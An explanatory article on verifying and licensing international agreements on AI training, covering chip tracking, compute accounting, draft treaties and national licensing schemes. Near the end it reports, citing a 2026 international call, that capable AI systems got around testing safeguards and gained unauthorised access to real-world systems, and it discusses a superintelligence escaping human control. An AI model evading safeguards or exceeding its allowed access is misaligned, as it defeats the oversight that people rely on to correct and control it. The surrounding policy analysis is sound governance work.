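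More ambitious agreements look distant. Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both want regulation, but VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, as saying that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Why a launch notice is a poor model

Satellites can detect a missile launched without notice, but not a training run. They can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment and power supply, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If a government reported some runs and not others, the recipient would have no easy way to tell.

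The sender would also gain less from announcing a training run than from announcing a missile test, because early-warning crews will not mistake a training run for an attack. The benefit would come more slowly, if rivals felt less need to rush once they knew what the other was building. But each would need verification to believe the other's notices.

Training notices are therefore useful only with additional measures that launch notices never required. Proposals for these measures differ in how much access they require to a state's territory and its companies' secrets.

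### Finding the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, examine how an agreement between the United States and China might be verified. They start with the chips, and would rather track them from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced AI chips, a hidden data centre may be hard to detect, and several data centres can work together as one.

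The simplest method needs no new technology. Each state reports where its AI chips are, and foreign inspectors visit, count them and install cameras to make sure none are removed. For the host state, this is close to a nuclear safeguards inspection, and the cameras remain as a permanent foreign presence on its territory between visits.

Alternatively, each chip can report its own location. Servers at known places send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make the chip appear farther away, but not closer. The chip signs the reply with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. Scher and Thiergart regard the main security problem as the risk that somebody extracts the key and uses a decoy to reply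 while the chip runs elsewhere.

A state gives up much less sovereignty by using chips that report their location than by accepting inspections. No foreigner enters the building, and the measurement may reveal only the chips' general area. But the state must buy chips with the location feature built in or add a separate processor alongside its existing chips.

Either method depends on first knowing where the chips are. According to Mint, the US government was investigating possible AI chip smuggling in November 2026. This suggests that even the country whose companies design most AI chips cannot be sure where they all are.

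### Ruling out a large run

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to show that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart would exclude data centres too small to matter and require "compute accounting" from the rest. Each of these data centres would keep a register of what its chips did, inspectors would check the entries, and the operator would show that the unexplained time is too short for a violation.

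The figures from the earlier example give a rough idea of how much chip time inspectors must account for. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A data centre with 30,000 chips has 263 million chip-hours in a year. If inspectors can confirm what three quarters of them were used for, 66 million remain, slightly too few for a hidden run of that size. But two such data centres would together have 131 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a run divided between them. A cheater who got more operations per second out of each chip than the inspectors assumed would also need fewer chip-hours.

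To confirm an entry, the inspectors could repeat part of the work in a separate data centre and see whether they get the same result. This requires the developer to hand over code and data, so both governments must trust that the centre will not leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order. Inspectors might instead judge the work from outside, for instance by its power consumption, but Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a state were trying to deceive the inspectors.

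They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas the text sent to and from customers amounts to very little data. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow only a small amount of data in or out. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment and would have to keep checking it, but they would not have to see any code.

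This option reverses the usual trade, because the developer keeps its secrets but the state accepts a physical limit on what its chips can do. If the state later wanted to use them for a large training run, it would need the limit removed, and whoever controlled the removal would have something close to a veto.

Scher and Thiergart also observe that more access can often substitute for missing technology. Governments could send inspectors into data centres now, while less intrusive devices would take years to develop. An early agreement would therefore have to rely on the methods that expose the most. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can reveal too much for a state's safety, and this applies with some force to a data centre that also runs military software.

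### Six ways to check a declaration

The fullest design comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a paper by RAND, an American research organisation, and its collaborators. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. It covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes smaller developers.

Their scheme requires much more than notification. For each large use of compute, the developer declares which models, data and code were involved, so that others can test whether these have the properties the rules require. Inspectors must confirm that the declared model came from the declared work and that its test results are genuine. They must also account for the chips in every known data centre and make sure that nobody is hiding others.

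They describe six layers of checks, each of which, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features inside the chip | The chip keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
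| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and a secure cluster repeats some of the work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected route | Loyal or few accomplices may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

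The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect states could still get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their working paper had not gone through formal peer review. They are confident that six layers are achievable because they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, not because they had tested working equipment.

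The layers would affect governments' sovereignty differently. Spying needs no consent, so it takes no authority from the state being spied on, even if that state dislikes it. Under a whistleblower programme, a government would have to let its citizens report on their employers to foreigners, perhaps about work the government considers a state secret. China would find that hard to accept, as would the United States where military contracts are involved.

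Some of the hardware could also restrict what developers do. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that saves copies of the chip's memory and can control which other chips it communicates with. If the device only keeps records, the developer still decides what to train, but if it also blocks work that lacks a permit, it enforces prior approval. A software change might be enough to turn a recording device into an enforcement device. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such mechanisms and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A state that accepted the device for reporting would want a say over its software as well as over the treaty.

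Some states might obtain chips in return for accepting checks. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and other countries, partly because it can't see what buyers do with them. Baker and colleagues argue that verifying how chips are used could replace sweeping bans. Japan made a similar trade when it accepted American control over its spent nuclear fuel in order to obtain fuel. The offer would appeal less to China, which is trying to build its own chips and, according to Mint, has ordered few of the Nvidia models it is allowed to buy.

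### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a simpler way to see what developers are doing, which is to have outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent for embedding evaluators with AI developers. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors were stationed at the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors at a plant in Utah. They could measure and sometimes scan what came out, but they did not tour the factory, where they could have learned how the missiles were built. An evaluator embedded with an AI developer would be closer to the work and might learn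 of a training run while managers were still planning it.

How intrusive this is depends on whom the evaluators answer to. If they work for an independent organisation chosen by the company, and report to the company or the public, no state has lost authority. The company can withdraw from a voluntary promise, though doing so may damage its reputation. If an international agency employed the evaluators and sent their reports to the Chinese and US governments, the developer's government would have foreign officials inside one of its most valuable industries. The evaluators still couldn't stop a training run unless the agreement gave them that power.

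### From a date to the weights

As proposed, none of these arrangements lets a foreign government decide whether a training run may start, and a run goes ahead if nobody answers the notice. By that test they all belong on the lighter half of the scale, but they differ greatly in what others learn.

| Measure | What others learn | When | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice | That a model exceeds 10²⁵ operations | Before or during the run | The developer leaves the market, or the state leaves the EU |
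| US–China channel | That an incident has happened, with details unsettled | Afterwards | Stop using it |
| Chip inventory with inspections | How many chips there are, and where | Continuously | Not yet settled |
| Checked workloads | What the chips did, possibly with code, data and weights | During and after the run | Not yet settled |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company lets them see | Possibly before the run | Withdraw the promise |

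Under New START, Russia told the United States where its missiles were. The United States could use that information to target the missiles, but not to acquire them. Model weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model's capabilities. A rival may therefore gain within hours what the developer spent months and billions of dollars producing. Code and data can be nearly as valuable, because they show how to train the next model.

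Much of the work on verification schemes goes into proving things about a model without revealing it. One method uses a sealed area of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved. The software tests the model's weights and releases the result without either side seeing the other's material. New START's inspectors did something similar when they counted warheads under covers. A cover is easy to inspect, but a sealed area depends on millions of tiny components that one organization designed and another manufactured. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

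Whether a government has good reason to object to a "declaration" therefore depends on what the declaration requires. Refusing to give the date, place and planned size of a training run protects little beyond the government's freedom to surprise others. It may be prudent, though, for a government to refuse to put its best model on a machine that a rival helped to build.

### How the thresholds lose their force

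Almost all these schemes use training compute to decide what to report, because it is easy to estimate in advance and large runs have tended to produce the most capable models. Better training methods weaken this link by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that this amount halves every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, and the 30,000 chips would finish it in 12 days. After another year it would fall below even the EU's threshold. By then, a treaty limit of 10²⁶ would miss models far more capable than those its drafters had in mind.

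Developers also improve models after the main run, through further training or by letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. California's law counts later training towards its threshold, but not the computing done while answering a question. Scher and Thiergart studied large initial runs and acknowledge that agreements may later have to cover these other uses of computing power.

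Distributed training creates a different gap. Six data centres with 5,000 chips each have the same computing power as one with 30,000. If their operators can link them without losing much speed, the six centres can complete the 96-day run even though no single site looks capable of it. Companies have little reason to scatter large runs while they are legal, but a state that meant to cheat on a ban would have a strong reason to do so. Scher and Thiergart therefore conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

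Each time states lower the threshold to keep up with improving methods, the same agreement becomes more intrusive. The operator of the data centre with 30,000 chips would have to account for more than 97% of its year's work to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, compared with three quarters for a run of 10²⁶. Many more companies would come under the rules, including some that had nothing to do with frontier models when their government signed.

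Someone must also have the authority to lower the reporting threshold. If every member has to agree, a single state that benefits from an outdated threshold can keep it in place. If a majority or an agency can decide, a state that agreed to report a few very large training runs may later have to report most of its computing industry's work without its consent.

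## International licensing of AI training runs and models

An international licence would make an AI training run unlawful until someone had approved it, so it could let people outside the developer's country stop the run. None of the schemes for reporting training runs does this. No international body has the power to approve or block runs today, and the people who propose licensing disagree about who should hold it. In some plans, foreign inspectors would decide on each run. In others, each government would license its own companies, and other states would at most set common standards or judge how well that government enforced them.

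### Approval by American and Chinese inspectors

The most detailed plan for approving individual training runs is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until developers can do so safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft sorts training runs by size.

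| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Written approval before the run starts |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from agreed exceptions |

These limits are low. A cluster of 30,000 chips that takes 96 days to perform 10²⁶ operations would reach the banned level in about 23 hours, and its operator would need approval for any run longer than 14 minutes. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have been illegal. The draft also bans further training above 10²³ operations for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

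Suppose a French company wanted to train a translation model with 5 × 10²³ operations. France would first report the run to the treaty's staff agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and give it supervised access to all the training code and data. The agency could refuse the run if it did not get enough access. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Each would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. During training, the agency could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

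The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, so a country such as France would have no vote. Each member could veto the agency's decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries lead AI development and that a small council can adapt the rules quickly. They leave room for more members, and accept that other powerful states will join only if the treaty suits their security and economic interests.

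For the United States and China, the arrangement resembles the ABM Treaty, which let each superpower block the other's new missile defences. France would be subject to a veto without holding one itself. In return, it would get protection from other countries' superintelligence projects and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

The draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a declared, monitored site. A government would have to give 14 days' notice and get the agency's consent before moving AI chips, even within its own borders. Under New START, Russia had to report moving a missile between bases but did not need approval.

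If the inspectors refused a run and the government went ahead anyway, the draft treaty would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. The other members could start with diplomacy and sanctions, then use other means to disrupt the project. Leaving the treaty would not restore the government's freedom, because the draft denies non-members the AI chips that members may use under supervision. By contrast, a country could free itself from the ABM Treaty's limits by giving six months' notice.

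Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency.

### Certifying governments instead of runs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed that companies apply for licences only to their own national regulator, so international officials would not decide on individual training runs. An International AI Organization would instead audit each country's AI rules and regulators, and certify the country if they met minimum standards.

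The idea comes largely from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ban a country's airlines from another country, but national authorities can. If a country falls short of ICAO standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar its airlines from the United States. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. Similarly, ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that break international shipping rules.

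Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods were made with AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. Punishing a violator usually requires governments to organise collective action, but under this rule it would happen unless they organised to stop it.

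If Brazil failed an audit, for example, its companies could still lawfully start a training run, and no foreign official would block it. But Brazilian exporters might lose customers in the certified countries, and a small economy might find this almost as compelling as a veto. Europe and Japan seem less likely to ban American goods if the United States failed an audit, since so many of those goods would involve AI. The pressure would therefore be weakest on the countries where most frontier training takes place.

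The scheme would expose fewer secrets than international inspection, because national regulators would examine the companies. Countries with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues still warn that states might try to use a monitoring body to gain access to leading developers' technology. Their proposal excludes AI built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect will take longer to control and be harder to control. A government could therefore keep its certificate while training a dangerous model in a military laboratory.

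*Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts more emphasis on chips. National regulators would assess and approve training runs in advance, and an International AI Agency would monitor and harmonise their work. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building on existing export controls, would back up the system.

### National licences and common standards

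Governments could also agree on licensing standards without creating a body to certify anyone. Each government would then decide on its own companies' applications, and if one was too lenient, the others could only complain.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out a national version. The campaign group would turn the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded into independent regulators with three kinds of licence:

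- a training licence for runs above 10²⁵ operations
- a compute licence for cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is the peak speed of only about 100 H100 chips
- an application licence for products built on a licensed model, granted automatically if they do not significantly increase its abilities

The regulator could order a model shut down. If a developer broke certain prohibitions, such as the one on AI systems that improve other AI systems, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its models and seek criminal penalties.

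A licence can depend on several decisions, as in *Certified Safe* (2024). Before training, the developer must get authorisation by describing the model, the timetable and how it expects the model's abilities to grow. The regulator also verifies agreed safety and security measures. During training, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to test each one. If the model passes, the regulator permits deployment on stated conditions. Listing the requirements in advance leaves the regulator less room to invent a new objection at the end.

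ControlAI's larger plan, *A Narrow Path*, also begins with national measures, which it says could prevent superintelligence for 20 years if governments carried them out correctly. International institutions would follow, to keep rivalry between states from undoing these measures. The plan relies on independent national regulators for licensing. Independence is hard to secure in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party, and any government that wants its own companies to win may pressure the officials who license them.

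Some proposals would move part of the licensing decision abroad. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes letting an international network of safety institutes pause AI development above a compute threshold. If the network could overrule the developer's own government, that government would have accepted an international veto, even though national institutes would exercise it.

### A meeting when a threshold is crossed

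On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". These powers are much weaker than those in any of the plans above.

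Convening states would not in itself stop a developer, because the call does not require training or release to pause while governments meet, or authorize them to order a pause afterwards. A meeting triggered by a model's abilities would also probably come after the model had been trained, since Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict those abilities beforehand.

The call includes a separate request to companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators. It does not specify who would make the tests mandatory or what would happen to a model that failed. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

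Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed the call at its launch, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. British prime minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

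The sponsors were flexible about the form of the institution. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, relaying Politico, reports that Finland's President Stubb preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. The IAEA comparison doesn't settle whether the institution would give prior approval or only verify, since the agency's Statute lets it approve reactor designs in projects it assists, while under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it only verifies. The functions named in the call are closer to verification.

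### How the designs compare

The questions about disclosure, timing, refusal, silence and exit give very different answers for these four designs.

| | Inspectors approve runs | A body certifies states | States license to common standards | States meet at a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the state discloses | All code and data for the run | Its rules and how its regulators apply them | Mainly what the shared standards require | Not settled |
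| When | Before the run | During audits | Not settled | Probably after training |
| Who can say no | The American or the Chinese inspector | The body, to the state but not to a run | The state's own regulator | Nobody |
| If nobody answers | The run cannot start | Runs continue, but a new applicant stays uncertified | The company waits | The run continues |
| If the state leaves | It loses its right to AI chips | It loses trade | It can change its own law | Nothing binds it |
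| What a refusal does | Stops the run | Closes foreign markets | Stops the company, unless the government changes the rule | No power to refuse |

A failure to respond would be particularly dangerous under the draft treaty because both inspectors must be at the site. The visa dispute that helped block New START inspections in 2022 did not stop the United States or Russia from operating their missiles. A similar dispute between the United States and China could halt every training run that needed a licence, including runs in countries outside the dispute.

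National licensing can be strict on companies while taking almost no sovereignty from the state. The regulator ControlAI proposes could put a developer out of business, but the government could still overrule it by changing the law. If the government had promised other states to maintain the standards, it would be less free to relax them, but no foreign official could decide whether a particular training run went ahead.

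### What governments have done so far

The United States has rejected mandatory licensing in principle but has restricted particular models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 offers developers a voluntary government review lasting up to 30 days, down from 90 in a draft. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

In the same month, a US government directive led Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days. *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call — This Is the Reckoning* (2026), a statement by the industry body European AI Forum, describes the directive as blocking foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. The US government had in effect stopped the use of two finished models without having a general licensing system.

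American agencies may be able to track and license AI hardware and the creation of frontier models without a new law. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* examines current legal powers that could support such a system. A president could use these powers selectively, and a successor could stop using them.

China requires a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering the service to the Chinese public. Legally this is a filing, but companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it, so it works much like a licence. The rules cover only models offered to the public, so a laboratory can train a very capable model and use it internally without this approval.

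In the European Union, a developer can release a general-purpose model without the Commission's permission. The Commission can later ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American company can avoid these powers by staying out of the European market, and the US government has given the Commission no authority over training in the United States.

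None of these three systems generally requires permission for a large training run. China intervenes before a model's public launch, the European Commission can intervene after it, and the US order offers a review that developers may refuse. An international licence for training would therefore require most governments to create a domestic power that they do not yet use, and then share it with other governments.

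### A government's own veto and a foreign one

Under a national licence, a government takes over a decision from a company, but an international licence requires the government to give that decision up to someone else. Washington's actions in June fit this distinction, as the administration would not require licences but was still willing to restrict Anthropic's models when it chose to. After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that both leaders wanted regulation but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

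Trump's objection therefore concerns who would decide to stop an AI model, more than whether a government should ever stop one. One directive and one remark are weak evidence of how an administration would respond to a treaty offer, especially one that gave it equal power over China. But they make it unlikely that Washington would accept a council in which other states could outvote it.

The directive also left European states with less practical control. Their users depended on models that a foreign government could cut off, and the European governments had no say. This is not a sovereignty cost in the sense used for treaties, because these states had made no commitment. The European AI Forum responded by demanding a summit on AI sovereignty.

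In the republished Kashmir Life article *Has AI Governance Reached a Turning Point?*, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned of a more fragmented global AI landscape. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) describes heavy state investment in domestic computing infrastructure and models as a defining trend of the mid-2020s. If these efforts succeed, more countries will be able to train advanced models, and an international licensing body will have more training runs to check. Those countries will also have less to fear from losing access to American models or chips. The United States may have made a shared veto harder to negotiate by using its own against foreigners.

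### Punishment that comes too late

The main argument for prior approval is that some harm cannot be undone. If a state breaks a limit on warships, its rivals can build more ships in response. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence that escaped human control could permanently disempower humanity, after which nobody could punish the state that built it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a training run is worth 100 to a state and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If others will punish the state only after a disaster, the penalty must exceed 1,000 to deter it, because

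0.1 × 1,000 = 100

If a disaster would leave nobody able to impose the treaty's penalties, the expected punishment for causing it is zero, however severe those penalties are. In that case, only restraints that apply before the disaster are useful.

Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of future AI advances causing human extinction at around 10%, and that societies tolerate far smaller risks from nuclear power. The 10% covers AI development as a whole, and most individual runs presumably carry a much smaller risk. The figure therefore supports caution about AI in general more than it supports requiring approval for every run above 10²² operations.

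Recent incidents strengthen the case for acting before release. According to the September call, capable systems have got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Some of this happened while companies were still training or testing the models. China's launch rules would not have applied at that stage, and a power to withdraw models from a market would have come too late.

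A treaty can let states act early without giving anyone a veto over individual runs. It can set a limit in advance and penalise a state for exceeding it, whether or not harm follows, just as traffic law punishes drunk drivers who have not hit anyone. If inspectors can detect an illegal 96-day run in its second week, other states have time to respond before it ends. The draft treaty's ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations is largely a fixed limit of this kind. A state that accepts such a limit also knows from the start what it is giving up.

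A fixed limit treats a harmless medical model and a dangerous general one alike, whereas approval lets a regulator distinguish between them. It is doubtful that a regulator could do this well, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the model's abilities, but use compute as an available substitute. Inspectors under their proposal would mostly check the size and method of training runs. An honest inspector might often have no good basis for approving or refusing a run, and a hostile one could easily find a pretext for refusal.

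Governments may also see irreversible harm in waiting, because they might never catch up if a rival secretly built a much more powerful AI while they obeyed the rules. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse central control of chips and tracking of researchers, but think a race would concentrate power even more dangerously.

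The argument from irreversible harm is strongest where a single run might produce something nobody could contain and where inspectors can recognise such a run beforehand. It is much weaker for routine training, which a fixed limit or a national regulator could handle with less loss of sovereignty.

### Making approval cheaper

A treaty could treat an application as approved unless a large majority objected. For instance, if a body of 15 states required ten objections, a bloc of nine hostile states could not block a run. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a similar default for challenge inspections. Most of the burden on the applicant would then come from delay, as the comparison of voting rules showed.

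The same default would let a dangerous run proceed if the reviewers were divided or overworked, which is a serious weakness if the purpose is to prevent irreversible harm. A treaty could limit this risk by presuming approval for familiar types of model and requiring a positive vote for unusually large runs or new methods. The draft by Scher and colleagues already allows a presumption of approval for activities the agency considers safe, such as some work on self-driving cars and medical technology.

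Fixed deadlines would limit delay. If a developer could not begin until a review had ended, a 30-day review would extend a 96-day project by 31%, and a 90-day review by 94%. Developers could avoid much of this delay by applying while they were still preparing data and equipment. The deadline would have to run from the day the information arrived, like the four-month wait for new warships. The US government cut its own review to 30 days even though that review is voluntary for developers, so it would be unlikely to give foreign reviewers much longer.

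Narrow thresholds would limit how many decisions a state had to share. A licence required only above 10²⁶ operations would leave nearly all developers alone. But better training methods would erode it, as they erode reporting thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To cover the same abilities after three years, the threshold would have to fall to

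10²⁶ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

This is below the level at which European developers must now notify the Commission. On the same estimate, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² in just over four years.

The proposal would restrict research that produces better AI methods. By its estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. A state would need permission for fewer runs than under a lower compute threshold, but it would have to tell its scientists which problems they may not work on. Many governments would probably find that harder to accept.

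Under the draft treaty, the head of the agency can change the threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it. This protects those two countries against a gradual expansion of the agency's power, but other members would be bound by whatever the two decided.

Rewards could persuade many of those members to accept licensing. A country without its own chip industry might accept it in return for a secure supply of chips, much as Japan accepted American consent rules to obtain nuclear fuel. Trager and colleagues also propose market access as a reward, and cite a study that found treaties with a trade component achieved their intended effects much more often than others.

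Such rewards would matter less to the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, and to China, which is building its own. Each could mainly offer the other its own restraint, and the exchange would be unequal because, as Scher and colleagues concede, the United States would give up its lead in AI under their treaty. A president who signed it would have to believe that a veto over China's future training runs was worth more than that lead.
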